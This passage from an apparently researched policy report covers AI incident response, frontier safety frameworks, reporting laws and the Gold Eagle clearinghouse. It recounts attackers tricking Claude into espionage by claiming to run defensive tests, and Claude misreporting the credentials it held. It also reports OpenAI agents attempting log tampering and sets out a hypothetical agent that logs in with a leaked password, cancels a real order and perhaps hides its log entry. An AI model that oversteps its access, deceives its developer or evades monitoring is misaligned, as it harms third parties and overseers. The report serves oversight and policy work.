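The containment plan sits inside a wider response policy, for which Brennen lists nine topics. Four deal with people: who takes part, who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable, and who will keep the procedures up to date. The policy should also cover communications and triage, meaning which incidents to handle first. The remaining topics are more technical:

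- Reproducing the fault. Responders need standard steps for confirming that the incident happened and making it happen again, which for a model means saving the exact version, settings and input.
- Watching or interrupting. Security teams sometimes let an intruder carry on for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. This can make sense for a fraudster using a chatbot under several accounts. It is a poor bet with an agent that can do a day's damage in ten minutes.
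- Chain of custody. Somebody has to record who has handled the affected system and its data, so that investigators or a court can trust the evidence later.

Microsoft explains that a harmful answer can come from a combination of training data, later adjustments, the user's situation and the documents that the model looked up, so an investigation may narrow the causes without finding one defect that explains it. If a containment plan keeps the system restricted until the cause is found, the restrictions could last indefinitely or be lifted only because someone loses patience. The developer should specify in the plan what evidence is enough to lift them.

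The other guide, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the industry group whose framework Hengesbaugh recommended to companies. It is longer and closer to a working procedure. For containment, it suggests disabling the model's tools or going back to an earlier version, limiting the rate of requests, and adding temporary safeguards such as stricter filters or human review. The team then repairs or retrains the model and tests its safety and performance before putting it back into service.

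CoSAI also includes a sample table of responsibilities. The incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, the legal team advises, and the communications team is informed. Few public documents on AI incidents are this specific. The table doesn't specify whether the engineer can act before the legal team has given its advice, so each company has to decide that when it adapts the table.

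The coalition's sample playbooks cover too few types of incident. Its list of incident types includes biased decisions, harmful outputs and models that become less accurate over time, but all six playbooks in its library deal with attacks, such as poisoned training data, prompt injection and false memories planted in an agent. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, of which 95% involved no attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots and agents were common, so the share may well be lower now. Even so, a company that copies the six playbooks will have no playbook for incidents caused by its own models, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

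### What frontier developers have promised

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring, one covering governance and the other most of the remaining criteria, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

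One criterion is whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents, and the median for it is 25%. The table also includes what Stelling and colleagues found elsewhere in the frameworks about who makes decisions, although those passages are mostly about risk and releases in general.

| Developer | Incident procedures | What the framework offers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | Regular drills to test its emergency plans | Risk teams with authority to intervene; exact roles unclear |
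| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 50% | A promise to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| G42 | 50% | Incident response protocols | A governance board of four named posts |
| xAI | 50% | Fairly detailed steps, including a temporary full shutdown, all optional | Little detail |
| OpenAI | 25% | A halt to further development at its highest danger level, but nothing about withdrawing a released model | Company leaders, with an advisory group; the board can overrule them |
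| Amazon | 25% | Reports to senior leaders when a model crosses a danger threshold | Senior leaders |
| Magic | 25% | Limited detail | Little detail |
| Meta | 10% | Barely any mention | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | 0% | No mention | Designated senior executives |
| Naver | 0% | No mention | The board or its risk committee |
| Google DeepMind, Cohere | 0% | No mention | Little detail |

NVIDIA leads largely because of drills, which few of its competitors mention. xAI's framework says the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This wording gives a customer or regulator almost nothing to hold the company to. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they describe in much less detail how they would withdraw one.

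The evaluation has no separate criterion for response times, rollback or notice to customers, although a responder would want all three. The time limits OpenAI set itself after the July break-in cover its own monitoring of its agents, and do not commit it to withdrawing a product from customers within a set time.

The scores have several limitations. Incident procedures make up less than 2% of a company's total, so a high overall grade is weak evidence that it is ready for an incident. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment exists but did not test whether it works. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. And a company may have good procedures that it has never published. Google and Microsoft scored zero because an outsider cannot find an escalation procedure in their frameworks, but both have run large security teams for many years, and it would be surprising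 if they had no such procedure for their AI models.

Developers also revise their frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind did so during the study, and xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Stelling and colleagues note that the rewrite removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

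Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review, and governance. None of its main headings concerns incidents. The public may learn more about a model's dangers from the regular risk reports than it did from the old policy, but a customer who wants to know how Anthropic would withdraw a model needs a different document.

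### Untested playbooks and private plans

People who work on AI security see the same gap. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security resources and better standards for red-teaming, but did not make the top ten for importance. The experts seem to regard playbooks as a cheap, overdue improvement, and to give the highest importance to measures such as deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

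Gekker and colleagues call for playbooks written for particular roles, validated in advance and backed by exercises. Some of them work for companies that could profit from the agenda. Irregular, for example, sells red-teaming, and red-teaming standards came second on the list. They disclose these interests, and the paper went through independent review at RAND, a research institute. The interests seem less likely to have influenced the finding on playbooks, since the disclosure does not tie that recommendation to the companies' products.

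Playbooks need to be specific to each role because the same incident requires different actions from different organisations. When a developer withdraws a model, its engineers have to find and stop every copy. The cloud provider has to confirm that no customer is still running one. A hospital that used the model has to switch to its fallback and check the advice patients have already received. One general document is unlikely to help all three, and a rehearsal without the hospital won't show whether its fallback works.

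Developers probably have more detailed plans than the ones they publish. But a private plan can be as incomplete as a public one, as OpenAI's was in July 2026, and outsiders cannot point out its gaps. Secrecy is reasonable for some details, because an attacker who knows the exact alert thresholds can stay just below them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the job title of the person who can withdraw a model, the notice customers would get, or the date of the last drill and how many minutes it took to turn the model off.

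## Who responds when people use AI to attack others?

A developer that blocks an account or withdraws a model stops an attacker from using one product. It can't remove the attacker from a network they have already entered, because the network belongs to someone else. The developer, the victim and the government each see part of the attack.

| | What it can see | What it can do | What it usually lacks |
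|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The attacker's requests and the model's answers, often for several victims at once | Close accounts, tighten filters, warn victims | Any view of the victim's network, or of other companies' models that the attacker uses |
| Victim | Its own machines, logs and missing data | Lock the intruder out, change passwords, restore systems | The attacker's plans and the names of other targets |
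| Government | Intelligence about the attacker and reports from other victims | Investigate, prosecute, warn a whole industry | The transcripts, unless the developer shares them |

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best public example of a developer's response. A group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests.

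The response went as follows:

1. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the activity, because it had gone on long enough to stand out. The company doesn't say when it began.
2. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out how far the campaign reached, using Claude to sort the data.
3. They banned accounts as they found them, without waiting for the full picture.
4. In the same period, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.
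5. It then improved its detection tools, and published its account on 13 November.

When accounts are banned one at a time, the attackers learn from the first ban that somebody has noticed them, but waiting would probably have been worse. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and its human operator for 5 to 20 minutes, so the attackers could have carried out many more thefts during a few days of quiet observation.

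The same speed means a warning will often arrive after the data has been stolen, but the victim still needs the warning because attackers may still have access. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams after the first break-ins, and closing a Claude account would not have shut those teams out. Only the victims could do that, and they needed to know which passwords and machines to check.

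Anthropic was well placed to tell the victims what the attackers had accessed, because Claude had kept detailed notes for the attackers on the systems it entered and the credentials it took. But the notes were unreliable, since Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. A developer in this position can check everything first or send an early warning marked as unverified. The early warning seems better, because a needless password change does much less harm than an intruder who stays for another week.

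Anthropic doesn't say when it sent its notices, which authorities it notified, or when it considers a notice appropriate, so outsiders can't tell whether the targets that kept the attackers out were ever told about the attempt. There can be good reasons to hold back a notice, such as a police request for time. Anthropic could publish a rule that allows for such exceptions but otherwise commits it to calling victims within a day.

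Few cases can get this much attention. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. The company also sees only what happens on Claude. If a banned group moves to a rival's model, the rival has to identify it on its own unless somebody warns them. CISA's 2025 playbook offers a voluntary way to share such warnings.

### What the June 2026 order set up

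President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of its cybersecurity provisions aim to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them, since criminals can use the same models as defenders to find flaws quickly. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter criminals in the United States, but it will do little to stop state-sponsored groups abroad.

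The order's main new body is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which has three jobs:

- coordinating the search for software flaws, so that several organisations don't scan the same program
- finding flaws and confirming that reported ones are real
- deciding which repairs matter most, and helping to distribute the patches.

The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI developers and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 2 July as the deadline for forming it.

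The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. The number of flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair is unconfirmed.

According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle collects AI-generated vulnerability reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform where researchers and software makers already arrange repairs in private. The university's coordination centre has done this work since 1988, so Gold Eagle adds a large AI-assisted sorting stage to an established process. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would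 run it day to day.

Gold Eagle does not respond to attacks, though it might help prevent them by getting flaws repaired before attackers find them. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley advised clients in September to keep using existing reporting channels for active incidents. A hospital under attack by an AI agent, for example, would still call CISA or the FBI.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees a resemblance to the AI-ISAC, the planned centre for sharing threat information. But Anthropic's evidence from September 2025 was mostly about the attackers and their methods, so it would fit poorly in a system built to sort software flaws.

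### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Several experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted the design. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon centre lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also called a central store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target" and said the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships for the job. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He pointed out that Congress had already tasked CISA with raising awareness of flaws, and he wanted the agency restaffed.

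Funding for the clearinghouse is a reasonable concern. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury's 2027 budget contained no specific request for it, and the order relies on existing funds.

Stamos is right that CISA was the natural place for this work, but private companies can't do everything Gold Eagle could. They don't know which flaws foreign intelligence services are trying to exploit, and the government sometimes does. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. A list of 5,000 flaws wouldn't help a small water company, but a message could if it named the three in the company's own equipment and explained how to protect a pump controller that nobody can patch.

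Participation also depends on the legal protections in the 2015 information-sharing law. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In September the House approved a stopgap bill that extends the law only until 11 December, as Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported. K&L Gates adds that companies shouldn't assume the law covers reports sent through a university-run platform. This uncertainty gives cautious company lawyers a reason to advise against taking part.

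### More flaws than repairs

Finding software flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed.

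The figure may make the programme look worse than it is. Some of the reports are probably recent, and a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Still, many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a model doesn't give them more free time. If a developer sends a volunteer 40 reports in a week, it should include a tested repair with each, or at least say which ones are urgent.

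Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the fixes came out on 21 October 2026. Word of the flaws had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work them out before websites could protect themselves. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

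Those restrictions were ordinary containment. The operators accepted that some readers would be unable to reach a page, a small but certain loss, to avoid a possible break-in. Large organisations have staff who can make that decision quickly. But a shop that rents its website from a hosting company may not know that the site uses PHP, so the hosting company would have to act for the shop.

Releasing a patch doesn't end the danger either, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers with AI can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. SC Media UK found in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Quick patching probably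 helped, but the lack of reported mass attacks is weaker evidence that the precautions were necessary, since nobody knows how many attackers were ready.

For the next such case, a clearinghouse could prepare its message to hosting companies before the patch is public, with a short version ready in case of a leak. CyberScoop published a warning in July that the new body might work like a committee, collecting information but stalling on the hard tasks. One such task is telling thousands of operators what to do on the same afternoon.

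### Telling the government first

Some weaknesses have no single maintainer who could write a patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

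The early notice gave defenders in at least two governments a head start. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The British cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

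Secrecy makes more sense here than with an ordinary software flaw. An encryption method sits inside browsers, bank cards, phones and factory equipment, and replacing it everywhere takes years. Publishing the attack method now would help attackers long before defenders could finish that work. But secrecy also leaves owners of older systems unable to tell whether the weakness affects them, and guesses and partial leaks circulated instead. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

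The choice of recipient is also open to objection, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could use a weakness that nobody else knows about. The public statement limits that temptation, because everyone now knows to stop using the older methods. A developer that told only the government would be much harder to defend.

### Warnings about what a model can do

The two companies disclosed a weakness and, perhaps more importantly, that AI models can now find weaknesses of that kind. If two developers made the discovery separately, a third could soon make it too, and might be less careful.

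Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had proposed a system for reporting this sort of news two years earlier, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024). They based it on how security researchers report software flaws. A dual-use capability is something a model can do that would help both attackers and defenders. Whoever finds one, usually the developer, reports the evidence to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator passes the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to study the danger and prepare for it. This is meant to give them as much time as possible before the capability becomes common.

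EO 14409 created parts of this system, divided between Gold Eagle and a separate scheme for testing models.

| | 2024 proposal | Gold Eagle | Model testing under EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a report | A dangerous or useful ability | A flaw in a piece of software | A model's advanced cyber abilities |
| Who reports | Developers and other finders | Anyone taking part, usually with AI tools | Developers that choose to take part |
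| Duty to report | Legal, voluntary or both | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who receives it | One coordinator | The clearinghouse, under the Treasury | The NSA and other agencies |
| Who acts on it | Defenders in the field concerned | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Trusted partners who get the model early |
| Fields | Public safety and security generally | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |

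The testing scheme is the closer match. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models. Developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, who can use it to strengthen their defences before everyone has it.

Staff at IAPS welcomed the order on the day it came out and listed what it lacked. In Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Theo Bearman argued that the tests should also cover chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so that the government doesn't overlook them while watching for hacking. Joe O'Brien wanted the tests to include models that a company never means to release. The Hugging Face break-in five weeks later supported his advice, because such a model carried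 out most of it.

Their colleague Matthew Mittelsteadt suggested extending the clearinghouse into an exchange where AI and cloud companies share signs of malicious agents and work together to stop them. This would address the main weakness in the 2025 espionage case, where Anthropic could see only the activity on Claude. The companies would have to agree on what customer data they may share. A mistaken warning could also get an innocent security tester banned by every member at once, so the exchange would need a quick way to appeal.

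The voluntary design is limited because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. A legal duty to report would reach more developers, but the government would need experts who can understand the reports, and for now those experts may be scarcer than the reports. O'Brien observed that government hiring and security clearance are too slow for a crisis, and recommended a reserve of outside experts who already have clearance.

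### Who takes a warning about a biological weapon?

Developers already face this problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harm in the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Orlando radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and put stronger safeguards on such research in its latest models. The company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", the same qualification as in the espionage case.

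The recent federal documents give a developer little help in deciding whom to call when someone asks a model for help with a pathogen. EO 14409 and CISA's playbook deal with computer security, and the October practices concern agents that act without instructions. That leaves the general procedures for biological threats, which agencies wrote before chatbots could help with laboratory work.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Biological Incident Annex* (2017) assigns the criminal investigation of a suspected biological attack to the FBI, and the public health and medical response to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The FBI has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. When it receives a threat, the FBI consults other agencies on whether the threat is credible. A national network of laboratories can test suspicious samples. State and local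 health departments look for patients and trace their contacts.

Companies that make DNA to order have a clearer instruction, since a customer could try to buy part of a dangerous virus. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) tells a company that can't resolve its concerns about an order to contact the coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. An AI developer could sensibly contact the same coordinator.

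Suppose a monitor flags an account at 11 pm on a Saturday. Over three weeks the customer has asked increasingly specific questions about making a pathogen spread more easily, and has now asked where to buy equipment without attracting attention. The developer can suspend the account in a minute. Its evidence is a transcript, a payment record and perhaps a false name, with no pathogen sample or infected patient.

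The health procedures are of little use at this stage, because there is no sample to test or patient to treat. The FBI can try to identify the customer, and the developer can help by saving the account's records before any are automatically deleted. The DNA companies may have the missing evidence, since the same person might have ordered from one of them. The FBI is better placed than the developer to ask them all.

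The developer and the FBI would need to settle three details before that Saturday. They need to agree on what justifies a call, because many students and vaccine researchers ask alarming questions for good reasons. They also need a secure way to send the transcript, which may contain dangerous instructions and shouldn't be pasted into an ordinary web form or emailed to a general inbox. Finally, someone at the FBI has to be able to judge the biology that night or reach a scientist with clearance who can.

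Responders usually have more time to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack. Claude could empty a database in an afternoon, but a person who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and get experiments to work, which can take months. An early warning is therefore more useful, because the police may be able to prevent the attack. Once a biological agent has been released, a software patch can't fix the problem, and the response passes to hospitals that may never have heard of the AI developer.

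## What must developers report, to whom, and how quickly?

Developers can usually choose whether to tell the FBI about a suspicious customer, but some laws require them to report certain incidents. California has required this of frontier developers since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own reporting rules. The American requirements are narrow. California officials said the state's law did not require even the Hugging Face break-in to be reported.

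### The duties side by side

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, and all three define "critical safety incident" in the same words. Legislators elsewhere copied much of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53. New York's governor signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law on 6 July, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

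The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets exact reporting deadlines for developers that sign it. The other applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

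The last row of the table covers the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which is about hacking in general. It applies to operators of services such as power and water, but won't bind them until CISA issues a final rule. Mascellino reported in 2026 that the rule was still waiting for White House review.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline and what starts it | Recipient | Contents | Maximum penalty |
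|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short description; whether it involved internal use of the model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from determining that an incident happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it did; 24 hours in urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, as in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
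| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe an incident happened; 24 hours in urgent cases | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General; in urgent cases, as in California | As in California | As in New York |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest, from learning of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: relevant information and possible remedies. Code: also the chain of events, the harm and the cause, with later updates and a final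 report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems | The same harms, without the code's addition | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | The provider may file an incomplete report first | Set by each member state |
| US, CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered operator, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | What happened, the flaws and methods the attacker used, the data affected | No fixed fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |

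In all three states, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for not reporting. A smaller company with a very capable model could therefore ignore the requirement without being fined.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds:

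- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
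- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. If someone stole a copy of a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until somebody was injured, and by then it could do nothing about the copy.

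The same problem weakens the 24-hour rule, the only state deadline short enough to help people who are still in danger. The rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. A developer that catches a customer planning a biological attack, weeks before anyone could carry it out, therefore has no duty under these laws to report it to anyone, though most developers surely would.

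Only the deception category can cover an event in which nobody was harmed. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July, which is arguably deception, but for the category to apply, a developer would also have to conclude that the attempt showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, cites the California officials' view that the break-in fell below the threshold. It also reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI's own account of its response doesn't mention this notification.

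One argument for a high threshold is that it produces only a few, serious reports, so a state office with a handful of staff can read them all. The California Legislature wrote its definition in 2025, before agents had broken into systems on this scale. New York and Illinois also adopted theirs before the summer's disclosures, but neither law had taken effect by December 2026, so both states have had time to reconsider.

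The computing threshold also leaves out incidents involving models trained with less computing power. In response to the New York law, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 experiment in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If such a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, its developer has no duty to report. The developer may not know about an attack anyway, because a downloaded model runs on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents too.

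All three states must accept reports from the public, so victims can file their own. Officials "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Had Hugging Face submitted its 23-page account of what happened in July, officials would not have been required to review it.

### When the clock starts

Illinois, New York and California start their reporting deadlines at different points. Suppose an engineer reads an alarming transcript on Monday, and the company's lawyers conclude on Friday that it describes a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start on Monday if the transcript was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. New York allows 72 hours from either determining that an incident occurred or learning facts that support such a belief, so a company could argue that the period starts on Friday. California's 15 days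 start at "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define that word. Illinois has the best wording because a developer can't gain time by delaying its determination.

No reporting deadline in these laws starts when the event happens, so the weeks before Anthropic noticed the Philadelphia tip would not have counted. This is fair, but it gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic searched its old transcripts, and a company that never did so would have less to explain.

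GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which would at least allow that data to be searched later. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so the auditor could check whether the company is looking for them.

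### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The federal government has no law of this kind for AI developers, only a demand from the White House's Super Intelligence Force on 9 October 2026 for immediate disclosure of incidents and a remedy for any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the visa applications prompted this first "action" by the task force.

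The Force called disclosure a national security obligation, according to Axios reporting relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a sterner line: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A White House task force's statement does not by itself create a legal duty for a private company, but a developer that wants government contracts or hopes to avoid regulation has good reasons to comply.

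The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer's (2026) Tech Policy Press essay, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

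The process does not appear to exist yet. A month later, Michael was still discussing standard reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Nothing public shows that he has since opened a reporting channel, set a deadline or defined which incidents count. The 120-day period in Stan's headline would end in early 2027, but it is unconfirmed whether the reporting process is due by then.

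For now, a developer can volunteer information to NIST, the NSA and CISA through the channels in their October practices. A company that did so on the day it found an incident could reasonably say it had met the Force's demand, though it is unclear whether the Force would agree.

If Michael does produce a process, it could matter more than the state laws. All three states let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rule, once the state has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. Even a voluntary federal guidance document can qualify. A developer that opts in and then fails to follow the standard violates state law, so a voluntary federal process could come to carry a penalty. The October practices are unlikely to be designated because they set no deadline in hours for notifying the government. New York would still require a copy of each report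 at the same time it goes to the federal government, and Illinois would also require independent audits.

### A cancelled cheese order

This hypothetical case is set in 2027, when both new state laws will be in force. On Monday 1 March, a large developer is testing an agent on a practice copy of an ordering website. When the copy fails to load, the agent finds a real wholesaler's site, logs in with a password left in a public code repository, and cancels a restaurant's $3,000 order. Nobody had told it to do any of this. Nobody is hurt, and the wholesaler blames a clerk for the cancellation. At 9 am on Monday 3 May, an engineer searching old transcripts finds the session.

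| Regime | Does the developer have to report? | Deadline if it does |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 18 May |
| New York | The same | 9 am on 6 May, if the transcript alone supports a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | The same | 9 am on 6 May, to both recipients |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably not; the loss is small, and the login would have to count as a serious cybersecurity breach | 8 May, under the code |
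| EU, high-risk systems | No; an ordering website is not a high-risk use | None |
| CIRCIA | No; the rule isn't final, and any duty would fall on the wholesaler | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, on the Force's own terms | "Immediately", so 3 May |
| October federal practices | Voluntary; a control incident if the action was "significant" | None |

So on these facts the developer has no clear statutory duty to report to anyone, and the two-month delay makes no difference.

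The answer may change if the agent also deleted the log entry for its login, because that looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The lawyers then have to decide whether hiding a cancelled cheese order demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe. They could argue that it doesn't because the harm was minor, or that it does because a model that hides small things from its developer might hide large ones. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the law. It is also safer for the developer, since an unnecessary report takes an afternoon and a missing one can cost up to $1 million. But a company could reasonably defend the first reading, and the state might never learn of the case.

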